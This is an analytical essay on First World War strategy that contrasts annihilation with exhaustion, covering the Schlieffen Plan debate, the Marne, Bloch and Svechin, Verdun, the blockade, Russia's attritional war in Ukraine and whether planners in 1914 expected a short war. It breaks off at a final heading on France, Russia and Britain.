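This is the reasoning of the weaker side, and a planner who follows it can recommend an attack that he believes will probably fail. Suppose a government rates victory at 100, defeat at 0, and the best it can expect from waiting or defending at 20. If a failed attack is no worse than any other defeat, the attack is worth trying whenever its chance of success is above 20 percent. More generally, if victory is worth *w*, a failed attack *f* and the best alternative *d*, attacking is better when its chance of success exceeds (*d* − *f*)/(*w* − *f*).

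The conclusion depends heavily on the other two values. If a defensive war could bring a tolerable peace worth 60, the attack would need a better than 60 percent chance of success. If a failed attack would be worse than an ordinary defeat, say because it brought in a new enemy, and *f* fell to −20, the threshold in the first example would rise from 20 to 33 percent. Anyone defending a risky opening attack therefore has to show both that it might work and that the alternatives are bad.

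Delbrück disputed this after the war. He argued that Germany should have defended in the west, attacked in the east, left Belgium alone and aimed for a negotiated peace. The staff's historians replied that an offensive into Russia would have ended like Napoleon's in 1812, and that Germany could win only by beating France and Britain, its strongest enemies. Neither view can be tested, but Germany's options were not fixed. Ehlert and colleagues note that Germany's political leaders made no effort to find new allies. Pfitzner also blames the army, whose chiefs treated politics as outside their work, so when the strategic position worsened they had only an operational answer. In 1914 they carried out a plan they understood to be a desperate gamble.

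1914-1918-online reports that the German General Staff calculated that, by 1917 at the latest, Russia would be too strong for Germany to have any prospect of winning. This made an early war, as well as a short one, look preferable.

### The plan and the army it needed

In December 1911 the younger Moltke explained why the first blow had to fall on France, in a passage Annika Mombauer quotes in a chapter for Ehlert and colleagues. He argued that Russia could retreat into its interior after a defeat and prolong the war indefinitely, whereas France lacked large reserves of people and could hardly fight on for long after losing the first great battles. He was right about Russia, but his view of France is hard to square with the winter of 1870–71, when the French kept fighting after such losses. A study from his time in office also gave reason to doubt it, noting that the French army was six times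 as large as in 1870 and that the survivors of a defeat on the frontier could counterattack from Paris and Lyon.

France had fortified its border with Germany, so breaking through would be slow. Moltke estimated in August 1914 that an attack from German territory alone would take three months. Both he and Schlieffen therefore meant to go north around the fortresses, through neutral Belgium.

Schlieffen set out the most ambitious version in a memorandum dated December 1905, which he left to his successor. The German right wing would pass through the Netherlands and Belgium into northern France, go around Paris to the west if necessary, and drive the French army back against its own fortresses and the Swiss border. He gave seven-eighths of the western army to this movement and left one-eighth to guard Lorraine. The memorandum dealt with a war against France, and later Britain as well, when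 defeat by Japan and revolution at home had crippled Russia.

It also required troops that Germany did not have. Zuber, a former American army officer, counts 96 divisions in the memorandum, against 72 available in 1906 and 68 on the western front in 1914. Terence Holmes, who disagrees with him about nearly everything else, gives almost the same proportion in army corps, with 48½ in the memorandum and 34 in the 1914 attack.

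Histories often state that the plan gave the army six weeks to defeat France. 1914-1918-online puts the destruction of the French army at about forty days after mobilization. Holmes found no such deadline in the memorandum, and traces it to a conversation in May 1914 in which Moltke hoped to be finished with France six weeks after operations began. The marching times are a better guide to how long the campaign would have taken. A staff map of 1911 shows the right wing reaching the Somme, in northern France, on the thirty-first day of mobilization, and Zuber estimates at least twenty more days to get around Paris. If that is roughly right, the whole movement would have taken more than seven weeks, before any troops were sent east by train.

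German writers later condemned Moltke's changes to the plan. He put eight corps on the left in Alsace and Lorraine, which made the right wing roughly three times as strong as the left instead of seven times. He did this because French officers were advocating the offensive and the Russian army had recovered. He also decided to leave the Netherlands neutral. Mombauer shows that he called the country a windpipe, because it would let a blockaded Germany import goods through Dutch ports.

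Keeping the Netherlands neutral was insurance in case of a long war, but it made a short one harder to win. Without Dutch territory, some 600,000 men of the First and Second Armies had to enter Belgium through a gap about 19 kilometers wide, and they could not do so until Germany held the fortress and railway junction of Liège. The staff first planned to seize Liège on the eleventh day of mobilization and later moved this up to the fifth, so German troops would have to cross the Belgian frontier almost as soon as mobilization began, leaving little time for diplomacy. The attack on Belgium then united a divided British cabinet in favor of war. Moltke knew that this might happen, and said in August 1914 that he would have advised against sparing Belgium to secure British neutrality, because the delay would do too much harm. In terms of the earlier calculation, he accepted a worse outcome if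 the attack failed in exchange for a better chance that it would succeed.

### Whether there was a Schlieffen Plan

In 1999 Zuber argued that the Schlieffen Plan had never been a German war plan. He reasons that nobody would write a plan of operations for 24 divisions that did not exist, or leave East Prussia undefended when German intelligence reported that Russia could still send about 25 infantry divisions against it. He concludes that the memorandum was an argument for a larger army. Documents that came to light after the fall of the Berlin Wall gave him further evidence. In Schlieffen's last war game, in November and December 1905, the Germans stood on the defensive on both fronts and used their railways to counterattack first the Russians and then the French. Zuber believes this is how Schlieffen intended to fight. In his account, retired officers invented the plan in the 1920s to blame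 the dead Moltke for spoiling it.

Foley replies, in the volume by Ehlert and colleagues, that the evidence does not support so strong a claim. Zuber relies heavily on an unfinished manuscript by Wilhelm Dieckmann, an official historian between the wars, and the manuscript lacks the section on 1904 and 1905. Staff exercises mainly trained and tested officers. The army sent the reports to all 25 of its corps, which it would hardly have done with its secret war plan, and Schlieffen often altered the course of a game to make an officer's task harder or easier. Schlieffen also told the chancellor in June 1905 that Russia's army was getting worse and was unlikely to recover soon. Foley's strongest evidence is a surviving summary of the deployment orders. For 1905–06, before the memorandum could have taken effect, it shows 26 corps and 20 reserve divisions assembling north of Metz to advance through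 Belgium and the Netherlands.

Mombauer disputes the claim that Germany meant to wait for a French attack. In December 1912 Moltke wrote to the chancellor that an offensive against France would require violating Belgian neutrality, and he did not cite any French move as the reason. She also shows that officers were talking about Schlieffen's plan long before the 1920s. During the battle of the Marne, Wilhelm Groener, who ran the army's railways, wrote in his diary that the late Schlieffen's plan had been temporarily mislaid.

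Most historians have sided with Foley and Mombauer on German intentions. But Zuber was right that the memorandum was not a timetable for a war on two fronts, and his critics largely accept this. Holmes writes that Schlieffen, facing both enemies at once, would have relied on counterattacks and thought six weeks far too long to spend on France. The plan of 1914 was Moltke's, and it used Schlieffen's route with about 70 percent of the troops Schlieffen had called for, against a France whose Russian ally was no longer helpless.

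### From Liège to the Marne

The campaign opened well for Germany. Its troops took the city of Liège within days and the last of the surrounding forts on 16 August. The French attacked in Alsace, Lorraine and the Ardennes with little reconnaissance or artillery support, lost heavily and ended up where they had started. In Belgium the Germans pushed back the French at Charleroi and the British at Mons. By early September the German right wing was about 30 kilometers from Paris.

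The Germans had still not destroyed an army. The French and British had lost battle after battle in the north, but they had retreated each time before the Germans could get around them. The French had let themselves be surrounded at Sedan, and their commander in 1914, Joseph Joffre, gave up a large part of northern France to avoid repeating that.

Joffre used the railways to move troops west from the eastern end of his front and from his retreating armies, faster than the Germans could follow on foot, and assembled a new army near Paris. On 5 September it ran into the flank of the German First Army, which turned west to meet it. This opened a gap between the First and Second Armies, and British and French troops advanced into it. Moltke was in Luxembourg and had so little contact with the two armies that he sent a staff officer, Richard Hentsch, by car to find out what was happening. Hentsch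 found the Second Army's commander ready to withdraw and told the First Army to do the same. On 9 September the German right wing began its retreat to the river Aisne, where it dug in.

Some of what went wrong was friction in Clausewitz's sense. The clearest example is the failure of communication between Moltke and his army commanders. Martin van Creveld, in a 1980 study of the campaign's supply, found another: the transport columns fell into confusion at the start because Moltke had put more than one corps on a single road, and the army never sorted them out. The Belgians damaged the railways more than the planners had expected, although much less so behind the First and Second Armies.

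The length of the advance caused other problems that would have arisen even if every order had been delivered on time. An army corps on the march took up 29 kilometers of road, and a good day's march was 32, so the tail of the column had barely set off when the head stopped for the night. John Keegan calculated from such figures that the plan needed another 200,000 men to win at Paris, and that the roads of Belgium and northern France could not carry them there in six weeks. This shortage of road space also weakens the complaint that Moltke lost the campaign by moving corps from the right wing to the left.

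The right wing shrank as it advanced. It left troops behind to watch the Belgian army in Antwerp and to besiege the French fortress of Maubeuge. In the last week of August Moltke took two more corps from it and sent them to East Prussia, which the Russians had invaded sooner than he had hoped. They were still on their way when the German army there won the battle of Tannenberg, so they missed both that battle and the Marne. The men who remained were exhausted, and by the time the right wing was east of Paris it had passed its culminating point. In 2014 Holmes described it as stuck there in an exposed position, too weak to go on to the lower Seine as Schlieffen had intended.

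Creveld's findings do not support the usual explanation that supply problems caused the halt. Each army needed at least six trains a day and got them, even where three armies shared one line. The soldiers also lived off the harvest, motor trucks filled part of the gap between railhead and front, and no unit lost a battle for lack of food or ammunition. But all but one of the German armies had outrun their railheads by the Marne. Creveld concluded that, if they had won there, tired men, a shortage of fodder and the distance to the railheads would have prevented much of a pursuit. A German victory might therefore have led only to another French retreat.

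A defender falling back on his own railways can move whole corps in a few days, while the attacker has to walk across country where the defender has wrecked the track. Joffre used this advantage, which was separate from friction and German fatigue. German planners knew about it. According to Mombauer, the final deployment plan told the armies in Lorraine to hold the French troops facing them and prevent their transfer to the other wing. The armies failed, and with the French railways intact it is hard to see how they could have prevented the transfer for long.

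1914-1918-online attributes the decision to abandon the offensive to poor communication, too few divisions and the exhaustion of the troops. Only the poor communication was bad luck or bad management on the day. Planners could have predicted the other two problems from a map and a list of units, and to a large extent they had. Better staff work might have won the battle of the Marne, but it would not have given Germany the fresh troops to follow up the victory. Nor had anyone planned what would come next. Schlieffen never worked out the eastern half of his war in detail, and Pfitzner observes that the army's plans left it unclear how a war was supposed to end.

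After the Marne, the German army and its enemies kept seeking decisions by battle, but in the words of The American Interest, "battle itself became the wearing out process." But defenders of a strategy of annihilation can cite other campaigns, such as Germany's defeat of France in six weeks in 1940 and Israel's victory over Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days in June 1967.

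## The case for wearing the enemy down

The case for a strategy of exhaustion is that a large industrial state can usually rebuild a destroyed army in time to keep fighting. It calls up new men every year, makes new guns and shells, and pays for them with taxes and loans. An attacker who destroys its army gains only the time it needs to raise another. Germany, France and Britain had all lost heavily by the end of 1914, and all three fought on for nearly four more years. The quick victories of 1940 and 1967 came against states that could not rebuild their armies in time.

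*The Attritional Art of War*, an article from the British defense institute RUSI, applies the same reasoning to the war in Ukraine. It argues that wars of attrition depend on enough industry to replace losses, enough territory to absorb a series of defeats, and technology that prevents rapid movement on the ground. On this view, a state's ability to raise new formations matters more than how well it maneuvers the ones it has.

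Prudence is also a reason to prepare for a long war. A state that does so and wins quickly has wasted some money, but one that prepares only for a short war and fails to win it may have no shells or credit left for the second year. However, the resources a government holds back for later are unavailable in the first battles, which it must survive to use them.

### Bloch's forecast of deadlock

The most detailed early forecast of such a war appeared in Ivan Bloch's *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), the English abridgment of his six-volume study. Bloch was a Warsaw banker and railway builder who had spent eight years reading military literature and questioning officers. He accepted that governments could still start a war. He called it "impossible" because he believed that if the two great European alliances fought, neither could defeat the other on the battlefield, and both would ruin themselves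 trying.

Bloch's argument began with the infantry's new magazine rifle, which fired several rounds without reloading and could kill at a mile or more. Smokeless powder hid the man who fired it. He cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards. He concluded that everyone would dig in. Generals would at first attack in the old way, but would lose so many men that they gave up seeking a decisive battle. The armies would then face each other in a stalemate.

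Bloch thought that once the armies were deadlocked, the war would depend on the civilians who supplied them. He calculated that at ten francs a day for each soldier, the five continental powers would spend £1.46 billion a year just to maintain their troops, more than all the European wars from Waterloo to 1878 had cost. If Germany had relied on its own wheat in 1895, it would have had no bread for 102 days of the year, and mobilization would take at least half the able-bodied workers from its fields. He expected famine, bankruptcy and the collapse of the social order to end the war.

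Much of what Bloch predicted happened. Herrmann (2016), in *The Great War*, credits him with foreseeing the trenches, the hunger and the fall of the monarchies in St. Petersburg, Berlin and Vienna. History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* adds the usual qualification that he was right about the power of the defense but wrong to conclude from this that governments would not fight. This is a little unfair, because Bloch told the journalist W. T. Stead, in an interview printed with his book, that nations might still plunge into such a war.

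Bloch was right about the form of the war, but he made more revealing mistakes about how long states could endure it and which would give way first. He assured Stead that armies would not run short of ammunition, but they were short of shells within months. He thought modern Europeans too nervous to bear hunger and high prices for long, but they bore them for years. He doubted that governments could borrow enough in a falling market, but they borrowed and printed what they needed. He also believed that Russia could stand the strain better than its more developed neighbors because it grew more grain than it ate. Russia was the first of the great powers to collapse, in 1917, after its cities had run short of bread. Bloch himself had warned that an army's use of the railways might leave industrial cities unfed.

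Delbrück reviewed Bloch's study in 1899. He called it amateurish, and Herrmann reports that he thought its economic forecasts mostly unfounded. He also noticed that proving great battles futile would not prove war itself futile. He expected states to go back to the strategy of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, in which commanders tried to overthrow the enemy only when conditions were especially favorable and otherwise exhausted him gradually. Delbrück was right that deadlock would change how wars ended without abolishing them, but he was wrong to expect a war of limited means, because the states of 1914 had the men and factories to fight indecisive battles on an enormous scale.

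### Svechin on preparing for one kind of war

The First World War persuaded Aleksandr Svechin, a former tsarist officer who taught in the Red Army, that a state must decide before the fighting starts whether it is preparing for a war of annihilation or one of exhaustion. In *Strategy*, a book of the 1920s, he argued that it must choose because each requires different preparations. For a war of annihilation, it needs as many trained troops and as much ammunition as possible on the first day, since anything that arrives after the decisive battle is useless. For a war of exhaustion, it has to keep its farms and factories working and build up its strength over several years. Sending skilled metalworkers to the front in the first week, for example, helps with the first kind of war but makes the second harder, because they won't be there to make shells in later years.

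Svechin thought some states could not choose exhaustion. *Positional Warfare in Alexander Svechin's Strategy* (Garicano, Mappes and Kagan, 2024) explains that he believed a small country without much territory behind its front cannot sustain a static war for long. He applied this to Germany, which had to prepare to attack because the Treaty of Versailles had redrawn its borders so unfavorably. A large country can temporarily give up hundreds or thousands of square kilometers while it mobilizes. Svechin's theory therefore supports exhaustion for Russia but supports much of Schlieffen's reasoning for Germany.

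A state that plans a short war may also end up in a long one. Svechin listed several conditions that halt movement. Both sides may run out of the means to attack, railways may favor the defender, as they did on the Marne, and members of a coalition may each hold back to save their own strength. If any of these conditions can prolong a war, a government that has prepared only for a short one is taking a larger risk than its plan suggests.

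### How attrition adds up

The reasoning behind exhaustion can be written as simple arithmetic. If a side starts with *S* soldiers, tanks or aircraft, loses *L* a month and replaces *R*, it runs out after *S*/(*L* − *R*) months.

Suppose side A has 1,000 units, loses 100 a month and replaces 80. Its net loss is 20 a month, so it lasts 50 months. Side B has 1,500 units, loses 150 a month and replaces 100. Its net loss is 50 a month, so it lasts 30 months. B starts with 50% more units than A but runs out first. To last as long as A, B would need either 1,000 more units at the start or 20 more replacements a month.

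In the same example, if A destroys 500 of B's units on the first day and nothing else changes, B lasts 20 months instead of 30. This first blow is a great success, but B's reserves let it fight on for well over a year. A blockade or an attack on factories lowers *R*. It has no visible effect at first, but it keeps adding to the enemy's net loss for as long as it lasts.

The result depends heavily on accurate estimates, because the net loss is a small difference between two larger numbers. If A loses 120 units a month rather than 100, its net loss doubles to 40 and it lasts 25 months, so B outlasts A instead. Staffs at war often misjudge casualties by more than a fifth, especially the enemy's.

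The sum also leaves out several things that decide real wars, including the will to keep fighting. It runs until one side has nothing left, but under a strategy of exhaustion the enemy is supposed to settle before then, at a point that can't be calculated from the number of men or factories. If A's government gives up after losing 400 of its 1,000 units, for example, A lasts 20 months and B wins with a third of its strength remaining.

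Allies can change every number in the sum. A new ally brings its own troops and factories, and may join because its friend is losing, as Clausewitz observed. Loss rates also change during the war. Armies learn to protect themselves and find new ways to kill, and an army that has become too small for its front may start losing men faster. The sum is therefore more useful for showing what a planner has to know than for predicting who will win.

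### Falkenhayn, Delbrück and Verdun

Erich von Falkenhayn, who took over the German General Staff after the Marne, was willing to act on this reasoning. In *German Strategy and the Path to Verdun*, Foley argues that Falkenhayn gave up on annihilation and tried to convince the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Germany would have to negotiate peace with at least one of its enemies. Falkenhayn thought victories in the field could at best persuade that enemy to negotiate. In 1915 German and Austrian armies drove the Russians out of Poland, but the tsar refused a separate peace.

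Throughout the war, Delbrück wrote commentary in the *Preussische Jahrbücher*, the journal he edited, concentrating on the terms that Germany should offer. From 1915 he campaigned against large annexations, and he came to argue that Germany should promise to restore Belgium so that Britain would have less reason to fight on. This follows from the logic of exhaustion, because an enemy who can keep what he values most may decide that the war is no longer worth fighting, while one who expects to lose it will use up his last reserves. The German government never made a clear public promise about Belgium, and nobody can say whether one would have worked, since the Allies had other aims, such as the return of Alsace and Lorraine to France.

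In February 1916 Falkenhayn attacked the French fortress of Verdun. His memoirs, published after the war, include a memorandum that he said he had given the kaiser around Christmas 1915. According to this document, France was close to the limit of its endurance, and Germany should attack a place the French could not bear to give up, so that their army would bleed to death defending it. Svechin later called this kind of fighting a "material battle". Garicano and colleagues explain that the attacker forces the enemy to defend something valuable, such as a railway center or a symbolic city, and judges success by relative losses rather than ground gained.

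Nobody has found the original memorandum, and historians disagree about whether Falkenhayn planned the battle this way or only described it this way after failing to take the fortress. The American Interest calls attrition a "retrospective explanation" for both Verdun and the British offensive on the Somme, in line with the second view. Foley regards Verdun as the fullest expression of a strategy Falkenhayn had been working out since he took command. The question is hard to settle because the German army archives were destroyed in the Second World War. Foley also warns against relying on the German official history, because Hans von Haeften, who directed its first seven volumes, had worked during the war to have Falkenhayn removed.

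On either view, the battle failed. The French held Verdun largely because it had become a national symbol, although their commander, Joffre, had at first proposed to abandon the town. To that extent the memorandum was right about them. But German infantry had to take and hold ground under French artillery fire, and suffered almost as badly as the defenders. Most estimates put the losses over ten months at 300,000 to 400,000 killed, wounded and missing on each side, with the French total somewhat higher. Germany needed a much better ratio because it was fighting a larger coalition. The kaiser dismissed Falkenhayn in August 1916.

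The Allies did worse by this measure on the Somme, where they attacked from July to November 1916. Herrmann gives 420,000 British and 204,000 French casualties against 465,000 German ones, or about four Allied soldiers for every three Germans. Whether the Allies could sustain such losses depended on what they could replace. According to The Conversation's *Four things we get wrong about World War I*, they had only slightly more troops than the Central Powers but three times the economic output, and they built 89 tanks for every one their enemies built. The article concludes that economic attrition broke the stalemate.

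That conclusion is persuasive, but exhaustion only made victory possible, and the Allies still had to defeat the German army in battle. In the spring of 1918, Germany used the troops freed by Russia's collapse in a last series of offensives in the west. When these failed, the Allied armies, with growing numbers of Americans, beat the German army in the field and drove it back toward the frontier.

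### The slow effect of the blockade

The American Interest describes the Allied blockade and the German submarine campaign as the First World War's nearest equivalents to Delbrück's strategy of exhaustion. Harrison's lecture notes *World War I* (2019) describe how such economic warfare works. Food sustains soldiers and materials go into weapons, which together produce fighting power, so a state can weaken an enemy army by attacking those supplies. The method is indirect, and the enemy can respond at every stage by finding substitutes, rationing civilians or moving labor.

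Germany went short of food during the First World War while Britain fed itself adequately, even though prewar figures suggested that Britain was far more vulnerable. Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, report that Britain produced 35 percent of its food when the war began and Germany 80 percent. They attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption to the blockade, and most of the rest to a collapse in German farming, caused by mobilization that took too much from the economy for the army. Svechin would later describe this conflict between preparing for a short war and preparing for a long one.

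It also leaves open how much the blockade contributed to victory. Many Germans later believed that hunger alone had defeated them, a claim that the economic historian Mark Harrison rejects. The blockade worsened German shortages and gave the government fewer ways to relieve them, but Germany fought on under it for more than four years. A government that relies on a blockade needs other ways to hold out until the blockade takes effect.

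Germany's submarine campaign against Britain was meant to exhaust the enemy, but like Schlieffen's plan it had a deadline. In December 1916 Henning von Holtzendorff, the head of the naval staff, calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. Unrestricted attacks began in February 1917, and for a time the submarines sank more than that. Britain responded with convoys, rationing and more home-grown food, and the attacks helped bring the United States into the war in April. Holtzendorff had foreseen that risk but accepted it because he expected Britain to be beaten before American help could make a difference.

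### Russia's wager in Ukraine

Russia turned to a strategy of exhaustion after its advance on Kyiv, which it had expected to be decisive, failed in 2022. In *Russia's Attritional Theory of Victory in Ukraine*, Hamel (2026) argues that Russia kept its political aims but changed its method. It concentrated on the east and south, expanded its arms industry, and used drones and missiles against Ukraine's energy supply and industry as well as its army. Hamel cites an estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that Russian military spending rose by 41.9 percent in real terms in 2024, to $145.9 billion.

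Russia has gained little on the battlefield. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute that Hamel cites, put Russia's losses since the start of the invasion at almost 1.2 million killed, wounded and missing, or about 25,000 a month. It found that on many days Russian troops gained no more than a few dozen meters. These figures would be disastrous for a strategy of annihilation, but they don't show that a strategy of exhaustion is failing. Some of the wounded return to duty, and exhaustion depends on whether Russia can replace its losses for longer than Ukraine can.

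Hamel thinks the Kremlin expects to wear Ukraine down faster than Western governments can organize lasting support. Much of Ukraine's ability to replace its losses depends on those governments, so Russia gains whenever they hesitate. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, then resumed both after talks in Jeddah. Other decisions have made Russia's strategy less likely to succeed. In April 2026 the European Union completed the legislation for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027, two-thirds of it for defense. The NATO allies have also pledged €70 billion in military aid for 2026 and at least as much for 2027.

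Not everyone agrees that Russia chose this kind of war. In April 2024, Garicano and colleagues called the war positional rather than attritional, arguing that neither side was trying to win by imposing greater losses and that both wanted small gains on the ground or a return to maneuver. *Russian Views On The Future Of Manoeuvrist Approach* interprets the same slow advances as a sign that the Kremlin has accepted attrition, because faster results would require another mobilization. It also says that Russian military thinkers are looking for a way out of what they call a positional dead end. Russia may have turned to exhaustion because it could not do better and then found political uses for it. The American Interest makes roughly the same argument about the generals of 1916.

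Hamel says that Russia could present a frozen front, a neutral Ukraine or a divided NATO as victory. This flexibility makes the strategy harder to defeat but also harder to test, since its supporters can call almost any outcome short of collapse a success. Russia also has not always asked for terms that Ukraine might prefer to more fighting. In June 2024 Vladimir Putin offered a ceasefire if Ukraine gave up joining NATO and left the four regions that Russia claimed, including land that Ukraine still held. By Delbrück's reasoning, such terms give the enemy a reason to keep fighting.

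A strategy of exhaustion rests on the belief that the enemy will tire first, which can be as mistaken as faith in a decisive first battle. Falkenhayn believed France would tire first in 1916, if his memorandum is genuine, and Holtzendorff believed the same of Britain a year later. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, but North Vietnam outlasted American support for the war. Each side knows its own determination but sees mostly the enemy's losses, so both can sincerely expect to last longer.

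This mistake is harder to detect than a failed opening attack. The German army knew within six weeks of invading Belgium that it had not destroyed the French. A government trying to exhaust its enemy has no clear date by which it will know that it has failed. It can take each month the enemy holds out as evidence that he is closer to giving way, and the losses it has already suffered make it harder to admit that it may be wrong.

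## Did the planners of 1914 expect a short war?

Many specialists now doubt that the leaders of any country in 1914 agreed that the war would be short, and some think the Germans went to war fearing a long one. Germany staked the war on a quick defeat of France and was still fighting four years later. In the 1970s and 1980s, most historians explained this by saying that generals and ministers, in Germany and elsewhere, had expected a short war. Lancelot Farrar gave this expectation its usual name in *The Short-War Illusion*, his 1973 book on German policy in the first months of the war.

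Part of the disagreement is about the phrase "short-war illusion", which covers three things. A government may believe that a short war is likely. It may prepare only for a short war, whatever it believes, because stockpiles are expensive or because no office is responsible for them. Or it may doubt that the war will be short but gamble on a quick victory because it expects to lose a long one. The first is a bad forecast, but a government that gambles can forecast accurately and still lose. The gamble may not be a mistake if the alternatives are as bad as Schlieffen thought.

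Expecting a short war and failing to prepare for a long one are separate mistakes that are easy to confuse. Some governments make both, but a government can also fail to prepare for a long war it fears. CSBA, an American defense think tank, compares 1914 with 2014 and traces the failure to prepare to the "flawed belief" that a war between great powers would be brief.

### The case that the illusion was real

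In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that Europeans came to believe in the power of attack just as machine guns, barbed wire and railways were strengthening the defense. He cited Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, who claimed to prove mathematically that better firearms help the attacker. Foch reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch left out that the defenders can lie in a trench while the attackers cross open ground.

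Van Evera thought that this faith in the attack helped cause the war. If attacking seems easy, so does conquest, and every strong neighbor seems dangerous. A state gains more by moving first and has more to fear from an enemy who is growing stronger, so in a crisis it has less time to negotiate. In a book published the same year, Jack Snyder looked for the source of the offensive plans in how armies work as organizations.

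Van Evera supported his claim that Europeans expected a short war mainly with quotations. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, spoke of a "brief storm". In August 1914 the kaiser told departing troops they would be home before the leaves fell. During the July crisis Bavaria's ambassador in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to beat France within four weeks. The French parliamentary deputy Émile Driant said in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war.

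Some of these quotations are better evidence than others. A ruler sending men off to fight has reason to promise them an early return, whatever he believes. The ambassador's report deserves more weight, because he was informing his own government, but it concerns only France. The younger Moltke thought Russia could hold out far longer than France, so an officer could expect to be in Paris within a month and still expect a long war. But General von Loebell, whom Van Evera quotes, talked as if the whole war would be easy. He thought Germany would beat France in two weeks, then beat Russia, and then march to the Balkans to establish order.

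The chancellor's remark matters most, because civilians made the final decision for war in Germany, as they did in France and Britain. *The failure of peace by negotiation in 1917* (1991), an article in the *Historical Journal*, similarly claims that governments in general based their decisions in July and August 1914 on advice that the fighting would be "fierce but short".

Part of Van Evera's argument would hold even if nobody had expected a short war. On 30 July 1914 Moltke urged Austria to mobilize because every hour of delay gave Russia a head start. Joffre warned the French cabinet that once Germany had begun its preparations, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Such losses matter in a long war too, perhaps more, since the opening weeks largely determine which mines, farms and factories each side will have for the rest of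 the war. Statesmen could therefore feel great pressure to move first without expecting a short war.

### What the two Moltkes feared

Stig Förster (1995) and Holger Herwig (2002) argued that Germany's military leaders feared a long war and risked it anyway. The subtitle of Förster's article calls the short-war illusion a myth. Their best-known evidence comes from the elder Moltke, who told the Reichstag in May 1890, aged 89 and retired from the General Staff, that the next European war might last seven years or even thirty. According to the Hamburg Institute for Social Research's *The Ambivalence of Learning*, a 2008 summary of a research project on the General Staff, he repeatedly gave the army's leaders the same warning.

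Moltke was speaking in support of a bill to enlarge the army, so he had a reason to make the danger sound as great as possible. But the warning fits the war plans he had drawn up in the 1870s. The speech is weak evidence of what officers believed 24 years later, though it does mean they had all heard the warning from the most admired soldier in the country.

His nephew, the younger Moltke, told the kaiser something similar in about 1905, shortly before taking over the General Staff. He said that one decisive battle would not settle a war with France, and that the war would be a long and wearisome struggle that would exhaust Germany even if it won. This is better evidence than the speech, because he said it in private and had little to gain by it. But his later remarks about France, in 1911 and May 1914, were much more hopeful. He may have changed his mind about the French or remained undecided.

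Moltke's actions are more informative than his words. He spared the Netherlands, his "windpipe", even though this made his own attack much harder, which a planner sure of winning in a few months would not have done. Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, infers that Moltke did not expect a short war. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, since Moltke may have been guarding against a long war he thought unlikely, but he clearly took the danger seriously.

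German officers disagreed about how long a future war would last. Colmar von der Goltz warned in 1883 that such a war would require mobilizing the whole people, and he and Wilhelm von Blume, another leading theorist, expected a long one. But Stein finds that many officers, both among Schlieffen's pupils on the General Staff and in the Prussian War Ministry, believed a war fought by millions of men had to be short.

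### Why they gambled

The chiefs of the General Staff doubted that they would get a short war, but they kept a plan for one. Foley gives the simplest explanation, which is that Schlieffen and the younger Moltke both believed Germany could not win a long one. Neither had complete confidence in the plan, so they tried to improve its chances by making the army better trained and more effective in battle.

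Förster adds a less respectable motive, the officers' wish to protect their high place in German society. They owed it to the victories of 1866 and 1870, and could keep it only by claiming that they could win again. The Hamburg Institute describes how their fame faded during the long peace and they covered their insecurity with warlike language and calls for a preventive war. Herwig reached similar conclusions and thought they revealed a "much darker side" to the German decision. The motive is plausible but hard to document, because few officers would write down that they were risking a ruinous war to protect their standing. It also explains little that was peculiar to Germany, since Austrian and Russian leaders were just as afraid of looking weak.

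Mombauer's book on the younger Moltke portrays him as bellicose and ambitious, a man who hoped for war "the sooner the better". He also dreaded a long war, but the two attitudes are compatible. If the General Staff was right that Russia would soon be too strong to beat, even a poor chance of victory in 1914 was better than none later. This reasoning assumes that war was coming anyway, as many on the staff had come to believe. If there was a fair chance that the peace would last, waiting was a much better option than they supposed.

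*The New History of World War I and What It Means*, by the political scientist Keir Lieber (2007), takes the revision furthest, arguing that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. This claim is too strong for the German leadership as a whole. It may describe Moltke when he was more pessimistic, but it does not describe the War Ministry, and it is hard to reconcile with the chancellor's "brief storm". Lieber also denies that Germany went to war with a blueprint for quick victory, which is close to Zuber's claim about the Schlieffen Plan and open to the same objections.

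### What Germany prepared for

The evidence that Germany failed to prepare for a long war is much clearer than the evidence about what its leaders expected. The General Staff drew up the war plans, but the War Ministry controlled weapons, supplies and the size of the army, so it could block Moltke's attempt to have the state build up long-term stocks. Ministry officials expected the loser of the early battles to give up, and this belief in a short war was one reason they did not prepare for a long one. The General Staff was also unprepared, although Moltke, its chief, doubted that the war would be short.

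Nobody was in a position to overrule the ministry on the ground that the war might be long. Only the kaiser could coordinate the army, the navy and the economy, and Stein thinks the task completely overwhelmed him. The navy had prepared for a battle near Heligoland against a British fleet blockading the German coast at close range, but by 1912 the British were planning a distant blockade instead. In a 1913 war game, the German fleet went looking for the British in British waters and was annihilated. The admirals never produced another plan, so Germany entered the war with no naval answer to the blockade that Moltke was worried about when he spared the Netherlands.

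Historians also often cite munitions, because the armies ran short of shells within months. These shortages are weaker evidence than they look, because planners could also have caused them by underestimating how fast the guns would fire. If an army has 1,000 shells for each gun, they will last 200 days at five shells a day but only 50 days at twenty. An army that planned for more than six months of fighting at the lower rate would run out before the end of the second month at the higher one, and its shortage would look the same as one caused by expecting a short war.

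The French historian Jean-Jacques Becker has written that all the future belligerents planned for a rapid war decided by one or two battles. This is accurate for Germany, and it is compatible with everything Förster says about German fears, because a plan shows what its makers hoped to bring about, which they may have thought quite unlikely.

### France, Russia and Britain

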